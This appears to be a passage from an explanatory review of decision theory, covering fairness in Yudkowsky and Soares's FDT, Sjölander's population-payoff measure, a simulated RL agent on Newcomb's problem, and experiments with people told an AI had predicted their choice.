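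Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game that still poses a problem. It punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of a particular functional reasoner. That reasoner always loses when she plays, while other people can win. In the notation above, the copy's policy changes with hers when she plays but stays fixed when someone else plays, so the players face different problems even though the game is described the same way. They suggest comparing her result with that of a causal reasoner who has to act differently from his own copy. They don't know how to find the matching game in general, or whether one always exists.

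Their definition of fairness also excludes some problems that are relevant to the argument. Suppose the maker of the marble boxes bases his guesses on brain volume. An evidential Alice plays and almost always wins, while a functional Alice with no favourite list takes the $1,000. FDT earns less here, but the game isn't fair by their definition, because two people who press the same list can get different results. Read strictly, the definition excludes the smoking gene problem for the same reason, yet they cite a version of that problem as one in which FDT does better than EDT.

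### Teaching everyone the same theory

In June 2026 Arvid Sjölander of the Karolinska Institute proposed an explicit measure of how well a decision theory performs, which is the average payoff that would result if everybody followed it. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) treats the theory that people follow as a variable that someone could set, as a doctor sets a treatment. A policy-maker might set it through education.

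In Newcomb's problem, let x be the small prize and z the large one. Let c be the probability that the predictor expects two boxes from someone taught CDT, and e the same probability for someone taught EDT. If the predictor's ordinary record is good enough for evidential reasoners to take one box, the averages are

CDT: x + z(1 − c)

EDT: z(1 − e)

and CDT earns more when c − e is below x/z. With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001.

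The predictor's ordinary accuracy therefore doesn't determine which procedure earns more. Radford Neal's predictor sorts people by facts such as height and brain volume, which a course in decision theory would not change. If it used only such facts, c and e would be equal, and people taught CDT would earn $1,000 more than people taught EDT. A predictor who could follow the agent's reasoning would react to the teaching. If teaching CDT instead of EDT raised the chance of a two-box prediction by even 0.002, people taught EDT would earn $1,000 more. If the teaching fully determined the prediction, they would earn $999,000 more.

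Sjölander also assumes that if two theories prescribe the same act for everyone, the predictor treats their followers alike. This makes Yudkowsky and Soares's condition precise for this one problem, and it implies that FDT earns the same as EDT whenever both take one box. A theory that sometimes chooses at random can earn slightly more. For instance, if the chance of a two-box prediction were the square of the chance of taking both boxes, the highest-earning theory would take both with probability 1 in 2,000 and earn 25 cents more on average than a theory that always takes one.

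Sjölander proves that, for problems such as the smoking gene, CDT earns at least as much as any theory that has everyone perform the same act. The proof assumes that people have correct beliefs about the averages their theory uses, and that the theory affects their payoffs only through their acts.

The marble boxes show why the last condition matters. Suppose the maker can tell from a person's brain which list she would press, and that teaching her a theory changes only whether she plays. Then the theory doesn't influence the guesses. Yet people taught EDT play and nearly always win, while people taught CDT leave with $1,000. The theorem doesn't cover the players because they press different lists.

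Sjölander's measure shows which decision theory a policy-maker should teach, and a causal reasoner can accept that result. If teaching people EDT would cause the predictor to fill their boxes, CDT itself recommends teaching EDT. The causal reasoner can still say that someone already standing in front of the boxes should take both. The measure would refute her only if the best theory to teach must also give the right advice at the moment of choice, which is the point in dispute.

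### An agent that knew the predictor's accuracy

Experiments can measure what procedures earn, though the results depend on how the experimenters build the predictor. In May 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* reported a test of its cautious learning agents on Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $10. The agent chose a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy a, which the experimenters varied from 0.5 to 1, read this policy and predicted one box with probability p(2a − 1) + (1 − a). The expected payoff is then

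10 × [p(2a − 1) + 1 − a] + (1 − p)

Raising p helps if 20a is more than 11, so the agent should always take one box when a is above 0.55 and always take both when it is below. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy throughout and earned the corresponding reward. With a perfect predictor that reward is $10, compared with $1 for always taking both.

The experimenters gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The test shows that the program finds the maximum of a known formula. The experimenters didn't run causal and evidential reasoners on Newcomb's problem for comparison, but only described what they would do. They concede that an evidential reasoner would also take one box. They object to her reasons for doing so, which can't be inferred from her earnings.

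In this design, the policy also causally affects the prediction, because the program gives the predictor the policy before it fixes the payoff. A causal reasoner who could choose her policy at that stage would also choose a policy of taking one box. The simulation therefore can't show that taking one box is rational for someone who chooses after the prediction.

### People told that an AI had predicted them

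Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four online studies with 1,305 participants to see what people do when they hear that an AI has predicted their choice. In the studies with boxes, one box always held $1 and the other held $3 or nothing, supposedly depending on the prediction. Participants knew that the contents were already fixed, but heard nothing about the AI's accuracy.

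| Study | Participants | Condition | Gave up the sure reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | AI prediction | 41% |
| | | Random wheel | 26% |
| 2 | 601 | AI, after a chat with it | 42% |
| | | AI, no chat | 45% |
| | | Random generator, with or without trial draws | 15.3% |
| 3 | 303 | AI prediction, in imagined everyday decisions | 26.7% |
| | | Human expert's prediction | 36.6% |
| | | No prediction | 10.6% |

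Combining the first two studies, Naito and Shirado estimate that the AI label multiplied the odds of giving up the sure dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). It cut earnings by 10.7% to 42.9% compared with everyone taking both boxes. The loss is smallest if the AI always predicts one box, because those who give up the sure dollar lose $1 out of $4, and largest if it always predicts two, because they lose the only dollar available.

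The AI made no real predictions. In the first study it "predicted" one box for everybody, so everyone who took both boxes got $4 and everyone who took one got $3. The one-boxers' lower earnings can't count against EDT, because with these prizes it recommends one box only to people who think the predictor is more than two-thirds accurate. Participants in the second study put its accuracy at about 62% on average, whether or not they had chatted with the AI. At 62%, the expected payoff is $1.86 for taking one box and $2.14 for taking both, so an evidential reasoner with the average belief would have taken both.

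The people who took one box did not have noticeably more faith in the AI than the people who took both. Naito and Shirado suggest that they were instead more inclined to treat their choice as evidence of the prediction. A statistical model that mixes causal and evidential reasoning fits the choices slightly better than a purely evidential one. But some participants explained that they took one box to do the opposite of what the AI had predicted. If it had predicted that they would take both, the box they chose would have been empty, so their reasoning follows neither causal nor evidential decision theory.

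In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. For half of them the AI always predicted one box, and for the others it always predicted two. In the second group, the share taking one box fell to 30.6% by the last round. The AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. The improvement came mainly from people in the second group who had learned to take both boxes. Anyone in that group who took one box because of the AI's better record would have found it empty.
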